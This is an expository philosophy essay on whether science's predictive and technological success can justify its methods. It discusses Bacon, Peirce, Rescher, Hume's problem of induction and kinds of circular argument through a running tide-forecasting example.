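# Can the Usefulness of Science Justify Its Methods?

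## The argument from usefulness and the terms it needs

According to the argument from usefulness, scientific method deserves trust because it has yielded better predictions and technology than its alternatives. The argument belongs to the philosophy of science and to epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what makes a belief reasonable. Scientists and popular writers use it often, usually in a sentence or two. Many philosophers suspect that it is circular, because we seem to need the method it is meant to justify both to find out that science has succeeded and to expect more success from it.

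The English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon gave an early version of this argument in *The new Organon* (the *Novum Organum* of 1620). In aphorism 73 of the first book, he called a philosophy's fruits and works the "sponsors and sureties" of its truth (a surety is someone who answers for another person's debt). He concluded that a system that bears no fruit is frivolous, and he used this test mostly against other people. He complained that after so many years the systems of the Greeks had produced hardly one experiment that eased human life. The chemists of his day had found a few things, but he gave their theory no credit because they had found them by accident or by varying their experiments as a mechanic would.

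The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins gave a well-known modern version of the argument at the Sheldonian Theatre in Oxford in 2013. A questioner agreed that beliefs need evidence or argument, but observed that this is itself a belief and asked how anyone could justify it without appealing to the same standard. "It works," Dawkins answered. "Planes fly, cars drive, computers compute." He added that medicine based on science cures people and rockets based on science reach the moon. Open Culture's *Richard Dawkins on Why We Should Believe in Science* (2017) reprints the exchange. Dawkins named no rival that had done worse, and he did not explain why past flights should bear on future ones. The argument is worth writing out in full because his listeners could fill in both steps without noticing.

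### Four premises and a conclusion

1. *Comparison premise.* Scientific inquiry has given better predictive and technological results than its alternatives.
2. *Attribution premise.* Those results are due to the methods of science, and not to luck, wealth, power or borrowed knowledge.
3. *Yardstick premise.* Predictive and technological results are a fair measure of how good a method is.
4. *Projection premise.* A method that has done better so far can be expected to go on doing better.

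*Conclusion.* Scientific method deserves trust, and more of it than its alternatives do.

The comparison premise is a historical claim, since planes that fly count in favour of science over its rivals only if people who used other methods have done worse. The attribution premise says that science caused the good results. Rich and powerful societies have had both laboratories and good results, but it takes further evidence to show that the laboratories produced the results. Bacon was already making this kind of point when he attributed the chemists' discoveries to accident.

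The yardstick premise is a value judgement. Someone who thinks inquiry exists to make people wise, or to bring them closer to God, can accept every fact about aircraft and still reject this premise. The projection premise is about the future, so even a complete history of past successes would not include it.

Academic statements of the argument can be nearly as compressed as Dawkins's. Almeder (2007), in *Pragmatism and Philosophy of Science*, surveys pragmatism, the school that judges beliefs and methods by what follows from adopting them. On his account, a scientist can count as a pragmatist simply for believing that standard scientific methodology "generally" tends to produce beliefs that predict better than those of any other available method. These pragmatists can say that such success justifies the methodology. This version states the comparison and the yardstick explicitly, but the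 reader has to infer attribution and projection from the word "tends".

### Method and usefulness

In this debate, a method is a general way of forming, testing and revising beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method* distinguishes method from the aims and products of science, such as knowledge, prediction and control. It also distinguishes method, though less sharply, from the laboratory techniques and customs through which scientists carry it out. The argument from usefulness depends on the first distinction because it infers the quality of the method from the quality of the products.

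Many philosophers now doubt that all the sciences, and only the sciences, share a fixed set of tools. Paul Hoyningen-Huene, whose view the same entry describes, thinks that science differs from everyday knowledge mainly in being more systematic, for instance in the care scientists take to find and remove sources of error. The argument from usefulness does not require a single method, since "scientific method" can mean a family of practices: systematic observation, controlled experiment, and the testing of predictions. But the more loosely we define this family, the harder it is to say exactly what we are crediting in the attribution premise.

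Usefulness here means only predictive and technological success. Some pragmatists also count other benefits. Almeder reports that William James accepted free will partly because he thought the belief would motivate people to improve the world. Such a benefit may be a reason to hold a belief, but it is not part of the record that Bacon and Dawkins appeal to.

### Two tide forecasters

Suppose loaded ships can leave a harbour only if the afternoon high tide reaches a certain mark on the harbour wall. Every morning for 100 days, two forecasters tell the harbour master whether the tide will reach the mark. One uses harmonic analysis and the other consults an oracle. The first is right on 95 days and the second on 55.

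Harmonic analysis treats the tide at one place as a sum of regular waves. NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?*, a page by the US ocean and weather agency, gives the sum as

h = H₀ + Σ f H cos[at + (V₀ + u) − κ]

Here h is the height of the water at time t, and H₀ is the mean level. Each of 37 waves contributes one cosine term, in which H is the wave's average amplitude, f adjusts that amplitude for the year, and a is the wave's speed. The remaining symbols set where in its cycle each wave starts, including a delay specific to the harbour. The speeds come from the motions of the moon and sun. The amplitudes and delays come from a long run of measurements at the harbour because, as NOAA explains elsewhere, too many local influences are uncertain or unknown for anyone to predict tides from astronomy alone.

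The example shows the difference between trusting a method and believing a theory. A theory of the tides is a set of claims about what moves the water. According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Tide Prediction*, even the best predictions from the dynamic theory of tides are not accurate enough for mariners, so forecasters work from tide records. The harbour master can therefore rely on the procedure of measuring the tides, fitting waves to the measurements, extending them into the future and checking the results, while doubting any detailed account of how water moves in her estuary.

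The same holds for science at large. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rescher, Nicholas (1928–)*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues that it can remain rational to use a scientific method even if particular theses it produced are false. Bacon, in his aphorism, took fruits as a sign that a whole philosophy was true, which is a stronger conclusion than that its method deserves trust.

Reliability is the tendency of a method to give true beliefs or accurate predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) distinguishes a frequency sense, how often a process actually gets things right, from a propensity sense, which also covers how it would do in other possible circumstances. The harbour master's log gives her a frequency, 95 out of 100, but for next year she needs something closer to a propensity.

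Justification is harder to define without taking sides. On a traditional view, a belief is justified when the person who holds it has good reason to think it is probably true. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the person can show that the process is reliable. They don't say exactly how often the process must succeed, but the rate must be well above one half, so the oracle's 55 percent would presumably be too low.

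### What the harbour master has to assume

Someone counting an oracle's correct tide forecasts must trust the tide gauge and her own log of the forecasts, written before each tide came in. If the oracle answers that the sea will be generous, somebody must decide beforehand whether that means yes.

She must also decide what the forecasts are about. NOAA's published tables cover only the astronomical tide, and its *Tide Predictions User Guide v4* warns that they leave out storm surge and sea level rise. *Tide Prediction*, a page from the Virginia Institute of Marine Science, gives the example of a northeaster that pushed the water in lower Chesapeake Bay well above the predicted level on 1 January 2003. If a storm lifts the water to the mark on a day when the harmonic forecaster said no, a ship's captain will call it a miss, but an astronomer might not. The figure of 95 already depends on whether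 such days count as misses.

*Crediting the method.* Luck is the easiest rival explanation to test. Someone who guessed by tossing a fair coin each morning for 100 days would be right on 55 or more of them about 18 times in 100 such trials, so the oracle's score is unremarkable. The coin would reach 95 or more only about once in 16 billion trillion trials. The oracle may not even have needed luck. If the water reached the mark on 55 of the 100 days, a priest who said yes every morning would also have scored 55.

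Other explanations take more work to check. VIMS points out that a harmonic analysis by definition fits the measurements used to make it with the least possible error. Only days outside those measurements therefore make a fair test. A retired pilot might also be quietly correcting the harmonic forecaster's sheet. Or the oracle's priest might have bought a tide table, in which case some of his correct predictions would come from his competitor's method. To find out, the harbour master could run a controlled comparison by giving the harmonic method to somebody else in another port, without the pilot.

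Even in so practical a case, the measure of success needs thought. Counting hits treats all errors alike, but a wrong yes may ground a ship, while a wrong no delays it by one tide. If the harmonic forecaster's five errors were all groundings and the oracle's 45 were all delays, she might reasonably want a different measure.

To use the log to decide whom to hire for next year, the harbour master has to infer from its 100 past days to days that nobody has seen. Inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, including from past to future, is called induction. It can fail for ordinary reasons. If forecasters fit the waves to a year in which the river ran high, the high waters they predict will be too low in drier months. She can check for this, and for plans to dredge the channel, but she will judge the effects of rivers and dredging from past cases too. A harbour master who believed that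 long runs of success are due to end could hire the oracle on the basis of the same log.

### Two meanings of "pragmatic justification"

People who defend a method by its usefulness often call the defence pragmatic, and the word covers two different things.

An argument can be called pragmatic because it treats practical results as evidence that a method is reliable. The 95 hits, for example, support the belief that harmonic analysis tends to get tides right. The four-premise argument is pragmatic in this sense, and it needs the projection premise because the belief is supposed to hold for next year as well.

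It can also mean that there are practical reasons to adopt a method whose reliability nobody has proved. Suppose the log has burned, no other record exists, and a ship will never sail unless someone forecasts a tide for it. The harbour master may have good reason to hire a forecaster even though she has no evidence that the forecasts will be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives an example from Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who began this line of defence. A physician does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that if anything will, it is an operation. Some philosophers call this kind of defence a vindication, to distinguish it from a justification. It supports an action, and its strength depends on the stakes. If a wrong forecast would wreck the ship, staying in port may be wiser.

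It is easy to confuse the claim that science is reliable with the claim that using it is a sensible policy. In *A belated reply from Francis Spufford, who defends his faith* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012), the biologist Jerry Coyne allowed that philosophy may be unable to show in advance that only science reaches the truth about nature, and replied that "the use of science is justified because it works". If "works" means "has worked and will go on working", Coyne needs evidence that science is reliable. If he meant only that using science is a sensible policy, he needs to explain the costs and the alternatives.

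Almeder has a similar difficulty. He writes that pragmatists accept induction because there is no good reason against it and because it tends to produce beliefs that predict experience. He adds that anyone who dislikes calling this a justification may call it a non-circular vindication. But saying that induction tends to predict well is a claim about its reliability. If the only support for that claim is induction's past record, the argument is circular under either name.

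### The circularity objection

People judge that science has succeeded by using careful records, fair comparison and checks for luck, which are all parts of scientific method. Inferring future success from past success is also part of that method. The argument from usefulness therefore relies on the method it is meant to justify, which seems circular.

The complaint about standards challenges the comparison and attribution premises. It helps critics such as Paul Feyerabend, who denied that science has more authority than other forms of life. The complaint about the future challenges the projection premise and dates back to David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction. In *The Problem of Induction*, written for *Skeptic* magazine, Frey (2026) explains that anyone who defends induction by its past success is arguing that the future will resemble the past because it has done so before.

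Bringing in a different method as judge doesn't obviously help either. The philosopher Michael Lynch, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *How can we justify science?* (2012), argues that the second method would also need to be shown reliable. In the harbour example, the harmonic forecaster would have recommended the gauge, the log and the trial in another port anyway. The priest could propose asking the oracle which forecaster to hire, and if the harbour master objects that this is circular, he can reply that relying on her log is circular too.

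## Why pragmatists test methods by their results: Peirce and Rescher

The priest and the harbour master cannot agree on a judge, but they might agree on what they want. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American scientist and logician who founded pragmatism, compared methods by starting from an aim modest enough for the users of any method to share. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he wrote that doubt is uncomfortable and that people struggle to replace it with belief. He called this struggle inquiry and held that its only aim is to settle opinion. He argued that a firm belief satisfies us whether it is true or false, because we already think each of our beliefs true, though we may say that we want true opinions.

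This let Peirce ask how well a method does its job without first asking whether it is scientific.

### Four ways to settle an opinion

Someone who uses the *method of tenacity* picks an answer, repeats it and avoids anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce did not call such people irrational, since they do not aim to be rational, and he admitted that their faith brings peace of mind. Tenacity fails because people live among others who think differently. It occurs to them that those opinions may be as good as their own, and they lose confidence.

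Under the *method of authority*, a state or a church teaches one doctrine, keeps people ignorant of the alternatives and punishes dissent. Peirce thought this far more successful than tenacity and credited it with some of the great stone monuments of Egypt, Siam and Europe. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. Some will notice that people in other countries and ages have believed other things, and that they themselves hold their doctrine only because of where they grew up. They will then begin to doubt it.

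People who follow the *a priori method* talk freely and adopt whatever they find "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Someone else might prefer Kepler's idea that the spheres fit around the regular solids. Peirce compared this method to the development of taste, which follows fashion, and observed that metaphysicians had never reached lasting agreement.

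In all three cases people lose a belief when they realise that something other than the facts produced it. Peirce therefore wanted a method that let something outside human thinking fix our beliefs, and he thought the *method of science* was the only one. It rests on the hypothesis that there are real things whose properties do not depend on our opinions. According to this hypothesis, these things affect our senses by regular laws, and anyone who has enough experience and reasons enough about it will reach the same true conclusion.

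It is doubtful that the three rivals really defeat themselves. Kappner, in *Why Should We Adopt the Scientific Method?*, discusses the philosopher Cheryl Misak's objection that a community can adopt the rule of doubting only what competent people doubt, and count as competent only those who accept its guru. The oracle's followers could then hear about harmonic analysis every day without losing confidence. Misak answers that a genuine belief must be sensitive to evidence, so only science can settle genuine beliefs. Kappner replies that this makes the scientific standard part of the definition of belief. Peirce's own example of believers was the Assassins, who rushed to their deaths on command because they expected eternal happiness.

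Kappner agrees with Misak, however, that Peirce's arguments do not rule out the three rival methods. Peirce himself supplied some of the evidence against those arguments. He wrote that some organised faiths have lasted for periods that only geological epochs exceed, which suggests that authority works rather well if the aim is simply to settle opinion.

### What Peirce's reasons for science take for granted

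Peirce saw that his argument might be circular. He wrote that if the hypothesis that real things exist is the only support for his method, he must not use the method to support the hypothesis. He gave four reasons not to doubt either the method or the hypothesis.

One of Peirce's arguments for science is that practising it never leads people to doubt it, while practising the other methods does lead people to doubt them. To check this, we would have to observe the users of each method and compare them. A lack of doubt would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that the method is sound or that its users never look for problems.

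He also argued that anyone who is bothered by two conflicting statements has already granted that there is one way things are. This argument doesn't rely on scientific standards. But it shows at most that everybody believes in real things, and it gives no reason to think scientists are good at finding out about them.

Peirce added that everybody uses the scientific method about many things, and stops only where they do not know how to apply it. That is another generalisation from observation, but it may still be useful in a dispute. If the priest looks at the water before he wades in, the harbour master can ask why he trusts his eyes there but not at the tide gauge.

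Peirce's remaining reason is that scientific investigation has had "the most wonderful triumphs in the way of settling opinion". This is the argument from usefulness, with success measured by agreement instead of aircraft, and it needs the same premises about comparison and about the future. Agreement is also a strange measure for Peirce to rely on, since he had just remarked that a general massacre can settle opinion very effectively. To explain why agreement among scientists is worth more, he has to say something about how they reached it. He does so at the end of the essay, where he says that a person should reflect that he wants his opinions "to coincide with the fact", and that only science gives him reason to expect this. That aim is more demanding than the one Peirce began with, and a believer in authority will reply that his doctrine already coincides with the facts.

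Peirce might not have minded, because he held that a demonstration needs only premises that nobody actually doubts. He knew of no one with a real doubt about science, so he thought it would be "the merest babble" to say more. This is a reasonable way to address readers who already trust science, but the priest does not.

### Does science correct itself?

Elsewhere Peirce gave a different reason for trusting induction, based more on how the method works than on what it has achieved. He argued that an inductive conclusion may be wrong at any stage, but that we will correct the error if we keep applying the same method. Philosophers call this the self-correction thesis.

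It is easiest to see in sampling. Suppose 30 percent of the sacks in a large cargo of grain are damp, and an inspector opens sacks at random to estimate the figure. The typical error of his estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true proportion and n is the number of sacks he opens. With 10 sacks the typical error is about 14 percentage points, and he will miss by 20 points or more about three times in ten. With 100 sacks the typical error falls to under 5 points, and with 1,000 to about 1.4. The inspector does not need to know the right answer or find a better method. He only has to keep opening sacks.

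But he must choose them at random. If he takes them all from the top of the hold, where the rain came in, he will get closer and closer to the wrong number. He also has an advantage over the harbour master because every sack is already in the hold, while nobody can draw a random sample that includes next year's tides.

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, objected that Peirce had shown self-correction only for quantitative induction of this sort. Scientists spend much of their time testing theories, and more data won't correct a refuted theory the way it corrects a numerical estimate. In Peirce's own account, Kepler tried twenty-two wrong hypotheses about the orbit of Mars and found the right one "by the mere exhaustion of his invention". Kepler could tell from the observations that each wrong hypothesis had failed,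 but he had no procedure for turning it into a better one.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo thinks the critics have misunderstood how the correction works. Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, reads Peirce's induction as severe testing. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced worse agreement had the hypothesis been false. For example, if ten well-calibrated scales show that someone has gained no weight, Mayo argues that we can infer any gain is negligible, because the scales would very probably have registered a larger one. On this reading, the inference does not depend on taking ever more weighings to bring the average closer to the true weight.

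The severity of a test depends on how the investigators chose their hypothesis as well as on the data. Mayo's example is hormone replacement therapy. Suppose researchers look at 20 possible benefits, pick the one that seems most impressive and test it on the same data at the usual 5 percent level. If the therapy has none of these benefits, they still have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of reporting one. A harbour master who tried 20 worthless oracles and remembered only the best would make the same mistake.

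Severe testing can also expose errors in the data. Peirce described someone making a mortality table from a census who finds that far more men give their age as 21 than as 20. This is suspicious because people in the rest of the table prefer round numbers. The explanation is that young men like to be thought older. The investigator can estimate how many of the 21s are really 20 and get better figures than the census-takers had. Peirce, who had worked with astronomical observations, also noted that a star's position in a catalogue is far more accurate than any single observation it is based on.

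Mayo has a good answer to the charge that Peirce had nothing to offer outside sampling. She holds that qualitative and quantitative induction differ only in whether we can put a number on the severity of the test. But her answer also makes the thesis more modest. Scientists who test severely can learn that a theory is wrong, and sometimes where it goes wrong, but they still have to invent the next theory, as Kepler did.

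Peirce denied that severe testing assumes that nature is uniform, which Hume said nobody could prove. As Mayo explains, Peirce thought approximately random sampling was enough. A flaw in the randomness usually makes the conclusion less precise without invalidating it. A second sample taken in a different way will probably be flawed differently, so agreement between the two is reassuring. His only other assumption was that "the supernal powers withhold their hands and let me alone". Mayo gives the example of a scale that is correct for every known weight. To think that it goes wrong when the weight is unknown, we would have to think that our ignorance affects the scale.

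This is convincing for two weighings on the same afternoon, but less so for the future. Peirce claimed that thirty throws of a die are an approximately random sample of all the throws of that die. Those include next year's throws, so he was already assuming that the die would not wear unevenly in the meantime. Further tests would reveal the wear only after it had happened. The promise that we will reach the truth in the long run does not help either, because there is no limit on how long that might take. A method could eventually lead to the truth and still cause shipwrecks throughout the harbour master's career.

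### Rescher's move from beliefs to methods

Nicholas Rescher admired Peirce but gave up the promise of eventual truth. According to Marsonet's *Pragmatism and Science* (2013), Rescher replaced it with increasing success in prediction and control, and he shifted attention from theories to methods. He stated this view most fully in his book *Methodological Pragmatism* (1977).

Rescher agreed with the critics of pragmatism that practical success is poor evidence for a single belief. A captain who thinks a channel is cursed will avoid it, and if the channel is full of rocks, his false belief will save his ship. A true belief can also do harm, as when a captain sets sail because of a correct tide forecast and meets a storm.

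A bad method is much less likely to keep working. If the captain blamed curses for everything, he would avoid safe channels and hit rocks he didn't think were cursed. For the tide forecasters, one correct forecast is only weak evidence that a method is right 95 percent of the time rather than 55 percent, but twenty in a row are about 56,000 times more likely from the better method. This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, which is why Rescher wanted varied cases as well as many of them. A poor method might get twenty calm days in one month right for the same reason each time.

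His argument therefore has two stages. Success in practice supports a general method of inquiry, and the method then supports the particular claims that people reach by using it. On this view, we should believe in atoms because good methods support their existence, whether or not anyone has benefited from the belief. Rescher compared this to the difference between utilitarians who judge each act by its consequences and those who judge acts by rules and only the rules by their consequences. In the chapter "Methodological Pragmatism", Rescher (2020) describes it as a form of quality control. We can inspect each product or assess the procedure that makes the products, and he thinks assessing the procedure is more reliable.

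The two stages have to use different standards. If our test for truth were "accept whatever is useful to believe", it would be trivial that the test leads to useful beliefs, and this could not count in the test's favour. Rescher's argument needs a method, such as experiment, that people apply without considering whether the resulting beliefs are useful, so that we learn something when they turn out to be useful.

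Even a general method can succeed in practice without predicting well. *Pragmatic Justification* (1964), a short discussion note, mentions people who treat every rainy day as the first of two, although rainy days seldom come in pairs. Their rule predicts badly but still serves them well. So if Rescher measures success by how well people fare, he has shown at most that a method is good to act on. To conclude that it tends to give true beliefs, he also needs the plausible but separate factual claim that people who fare well over a wide range of cases usually do so because they are right about the world.

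### Getting off the wheel

Rescher designed the argument to escape an ancient sceptical puzzle. Floridi, in *The Problem of the Justification of a Theory of Knowledge*, traces the puzzle from the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus through Montaigne, who called it the wheel, to what philosophers now call the problem of the criterion. Otero's *Verdad y práctica* (1976) closely follows Rescher's version from his 1973 book *The Primacy of Practice*. Let C be the test we actually use to decide which factual claims are true. To check C, we would like to compare the claims that pass it with the truths, but our only list of truths is the one we made using C.

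Rescher responds to this problem by pointing out that people have bodies as well as minds. If C is a bad test, someone who only theorises will just be mistaken, but someone who acts on the results may suffer frustration, pain or catastrophe. We can therefore judge C by how people fare when they rely on it. Rescher does not count learning more truths, by itself, as success for this purpose.

Otero lists three obstacles to collecting such a record, and each concerns a premise of the argument from usefulness.

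To compare methods we need memories and reports of how people fared, and we seem to need C to decide which reports to believe. Rescher answers that we can use them now as plausible presumptions and correct them later, so they do not have to be established truths.

*The cause of the success.* People may have succeeded by luck, or for some reason unrelated to C. Rescher adopts the working postulate that C caused the success. He regards adopting it as a practical procedure, to be judged by its results like any other, and thinks that many favourable cases can later turn it into something better than a postulate.

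One objection is that C may have worked only until now. Rescher replies that he is not predicting that the method will keep working, but defending the practice of continuing to use a method that has done better than its alternatives in sufficiently many and varied cases. He considers this practice part of being rational.

The reply about the future is weaker than it seems. Nobody can demand proof of a policy, since a policy is neither true nor false, but the harbour master still wants to know why she should follow this policy and not the opposite one. If "rational" means likely to succeed, Rescher is relying on the projection premise again. If it means only what sensible people do, the priest can choose not to act as they do. Almeder reports Rescher's answer that such sceptics are blaming induction for not being deduction. That may be fair to a sceptic who demands certainty, but one who asks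 only for some reason to expect success isn't asking for a deduction.

In *Tracking Track Records*, the philosopher Peter Lipton takes a middle position. He argues that using induction to assess inductive methods is no worse than using it to predict anything else, and that the results of such assessments are worth more than Hume's discussion suggests. He concedes that they will not persuade anyone who refuses to use induction. Rescher's argument seems to have the same limit, since it can help people choose between methods only if they already learn from experience.

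### Does the world break the circle?

Rescher's argument forms a loop. Practical success supports our methods, the methods support a picture of the world, and the picture confirms most of the reports of success that we presumed at the start. He thinks the loop is harmless because we do not control whether we succeed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, his point is that we can override the constraints of reality in what we say, but not when we deliberate rationally and act. In *Lessons from Pragmatism for Philosophers of Science*, the philosopher David Stump argues similarly against relativists. He accepts that every inquiry starts from assumptions, but points out that those assumptions do not determine the results. He cites a dispute in particle physics that ended when one side admitted it could not keep reinterpreting the data.

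They are right that this makes a difference. If the priest asks the oracle whether the oracle is reliable, the height of the water has no effect on the answer. But if the harbour master uses a bad method, ships will run aground whatever she believes about it. Because her loop can fail, its success is some evidence for her method. Rescher also chose a failure that is easy to notice, since a captain does not need a theory of the tides to know that his ship has run aground.

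The first of two reservations is that the argument assumes an objective reality, which is what makes the loop harmless. Rescher himself says that we presuppose this reality before we begin rather than discover it from the data. The presupposition is modest, and the priest probably shares it if he wants ships to reach the sea, but going round the loop cannot establish it.

People also control more of their practice than the argument suggests. They choose their tasks and decide what counts as doing them well. For example, a port that admits only shallow-draft boats will have very few groundings, regardless of how good its tide forecasts are.

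### What a grounded ship proves

Suppose that the harmonic forecaster says the tide will reach the mark, and the ship runs aground anyway. The harbour master has several things to assume before she can blame the method:

- The forecaster applied it correctly, to sound measurements.
- Nothing that the forecast leaves out, such as an offshore wind, held the water down.
- The captain acted on the forecast, by sailing at the right time with the right load.
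- The grounding was not simply one of the five misses in a hundred that she should expect from this method anyway.

Stump concludes that every practice depends on a background of theories, assumptions and other practices, so when something goes wrong we cannot immediately know the source. The source of a success is unclear in the same way, because a careful captain can make up for a bad forecast.

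Checking these assumptions involves using the method. Peirce noticed that the test of whether someone is truly following scientific method "itself involves the application of the method". He saw this as an advantage, because it means scientists can reason badly and be corrected, whereas nobody can practise tenacity wrongly. It is more awkward for Rescher, because the diagnosis depends on someone's method even though the grounding does not.

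This also gives both sides room for excuses. The harmonic forecaster blames the wind, and the priest, when the oracle is wrong, says that the crew had offended the sea. Long records help, because the priest needs 45 excuses for his hundred days and the forecaster needs five. The harbour master can also ask what else should be true if an excuse is correct. If the wind held the water down, gauges along the coast should show low water at the same hour, and the forecasts should be better on calm days. If the priest can say in advance which crews have offended the sea, she can test his excuse too. He may refuse, saying that nobody should put the sea to the test. She will then think that he is protecting the oracle from its failures, but he has not agreed that excuses need testing, and the fact that the ship ran onto the sandbank cannot show which of them is right about that.

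## Three kinds of circularity and which of them the argument commits

Even if the priest gives up his excuses and accepts the harbour master's log, he can still ask her why those hundred days are evidence of anything about next year. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked the same question about all reasoning from experience.

### Hume's argument

Hume (1748), in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, observed that bread has nourished people so far, and that they expect the next loaf that looks the same to nourish them too. He did not think they should stop expecting this, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. But he wanted to know what reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one, since the look of bread does not reveal what makes it nourishing. Similarly, he said that Adam could not have told from the transparency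 of water that it would suffocate him.

To fill the gap, we would need some claim that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Uniformity Principle. Hume thought only two kinds of reasoning could support it.

Demonstration, the kind of reasoning we use in geometry, proves what we cannot deny without contradicting ourselves. But we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course. We can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. So nobody can demonstrate that the future will resemble the past.

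The alternative is to argue from experience. Hume held that every such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using one to support that assumption would be "evidently going in a circle".

Mathematics might seem able to show at least that the next success is probable. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published a rule for this. After N successes and M failures, the probability of success next time is

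(N + 1)/(N + M + 2)

For the harmonic forecaster's 95 hits and 5 misses, this gives 96/102, or about 94 percent. The derivation is a demonstration, but it treats the days like balls drawn independently from a single bag. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on induction, the Victorian logician John Venn objected that this is a physical assumption about the universe. If the channel silts up in January, next year's days come from a different bag, and the harbour master cannot use the formula to predict whether that will happen.

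The projection premise is Hume's principle applied to methods. We cannot demonstrate it, because there is no contradiction in a method working for three centuries and then failing. If the harbour master defends it from experience, she will say that forecasters with good records have usually continued to forecast well. The priest can accept all of those cases and still ask why she expects the next one to be like them.

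He would have the same difficulty if he said the oracle had guided ships for generations. As the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out, we judge any method of prediction successful by its past record, and therefore by induction.

### Premise circularity

Hume's circle is easy to confuse with a cruder one. An argument is premise-circular if the conclusion, or something equivalent to it, is among the premises. The priest might argue:

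1. What the oracle says about the tides is usually true.
2. The oracle was here before the harbour was.

*Conclusion.* The oracle is a reliable source of tide forecasts.

The first premise restates the conclusion, and the second is irrelevant. The argument is valid, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but nobody who doubted the conclusion could learn it from this argument.

"Among the premises" has to be read strictly here. If it meant only that the premises logically imply the conclusion, every valid deduction would be premise-circular, as David Papineau notes in *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*.

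### Rule circularity

An argument is rule-circular if its conclusion says that a rule of inference is good and it uses that rule to reach the conclusion. The philosopher Max Black gave an example in 1958. Let R be the rule that if most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B, the next A will probably be B. Then someone can argue:

1. In most of the varied cases examined so far, people who applied R to true premises reached a true conclusion.

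*Conclusion.* The next time someone applies R to a true premise, she will probably reach a true conclusion.

The argument is not premise-circular, because its premise is about examined cases and its conclusion is about an unexamined one. But the step from premise to conclusion applies R, with "uses of R" in place of "As" and "successful" in place of "B".

Like Rescher's loop, this argument could have turned out badly for its defender. If most past uses of R had failed, anyone following R would have had to expect the next use to fail too.

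Richard Braithwaite distinguished rule circularity from premise circularity in 1953. James Van Cleve, Papineau and Stathis Psillos later used rule-circular arguments. They thought such an argument can still support its conclusion, which is a separate question from whether it is circular.

Papineau's version lists past inductions that ended in general conclusions, such as "all As are Bs", and counts them as successes. But nobody has observed all the As, and he accepts in a note that we need induction even to know that those conclusions were true. Black's version avoids this problem because we can check a prediction about the next case by waiting for it. The harbour master's log has the same advantage, since she can see by evening whether the tide reached the mark.

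### Alston's track-record argument

Rule circularity concerns the step from the premises to the conclusion. An argument can also be circular in how we come to accept its premises. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) gave this second fault its name. It occurs when someone defends a source of belief with premises that we could accept only by relying on that source.

Alston's main example is sense perception. The simplest way to defend its reliability is with a track-record argument. With names and days added, it looks like this:

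1. On Monday Ann looked out of the kitchen window and believed there was a goldfinch outside, and there was.
2. On Tuesday Ben looked up and believed there was a tree in front of him, and there was.
3. The same goes for a large and carefully chosen sample of such beliefs, of which 97 percent were true.

*Conclusion.* Sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

The premises are about goldfinches and trees, not reliability. But somebody had to find out that there was a goldfinch, and the obvious way is to look. Asking a neighbour to look relies on the neighbour's eyes instead. If a camera records the window, someone still has to look at the photograph or read the output of a machine that analyses it. Alston imagines an ecology exact enough to predict a goldfinch at the window, as astronomers located Neptune before anyone had seen it. But ecologists would have built that science on observations,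 and would need more to apply it to this window.

Alston explains the dependence by asking what he would say if someone challenged his premises. He could answer that he saw the goldfinch himself. If the challenger asked why seeing it was a reason to believe it was there, Alston would eventually have to say that his senses are reliable. Anyone who really doubted this would have no reason to accept the premises. Alston need not have put the conclusion into words beforehand, because he already accepts it in practice when he relies on what he sees.

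This dependence comes from the way human beings find things out, not from the argument's logical form or the meaning of its sentences. A creature that could detect goldfinches without using its senses could offer the same argument without circularity. So we cannot tell whether an argument is epistemically circular just by reading it. We also have to know how the person offering it could have learned the premises.

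Alston calls a source of belief basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are all basic. The harbour's tide gauge is not basic, because the harbour master can check it with a marked pole.

Alston also discusses an argument similar to the one from usefulness. People who rely on their senses can predict and control events, and different observers usually agree, which suggests that the senses are reliable. He replies that we have to look to find out whether a prediction came true, and listen to observers to find out whether they agree. The same problem applies to technological success, since someone has to see that a plane flies.

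Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, had mocked this sort of procedure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports his remark that using reason to show that reason is reliable is as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. He will say yes whether he is or not. The remark fits the priest who asks the oracle which forecaster to hire, but it is less fair to Alston's track record, which could have come out badly. For example, someone who sees a stick in water as bent and then feels that it is straight has used touch to detect an error in sight.

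### The problem of the criterion

One way to avoid epistemic circularity would be to insist that people establish the reliability of a source before they rely on it for anything. This brings back the wheel that Rescher tried to get off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the problem as two claims:

1. We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
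2. We can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

If both claims are correct, we can never begin. The harbour master needs a sound method of telling hits from misses before she can fill in her log, but she can't call a method sound until she has seen it get some cases right.

Checking one source against another only postpones the difficulty, because she has a limited number of sources and will eventually have to reuse one.

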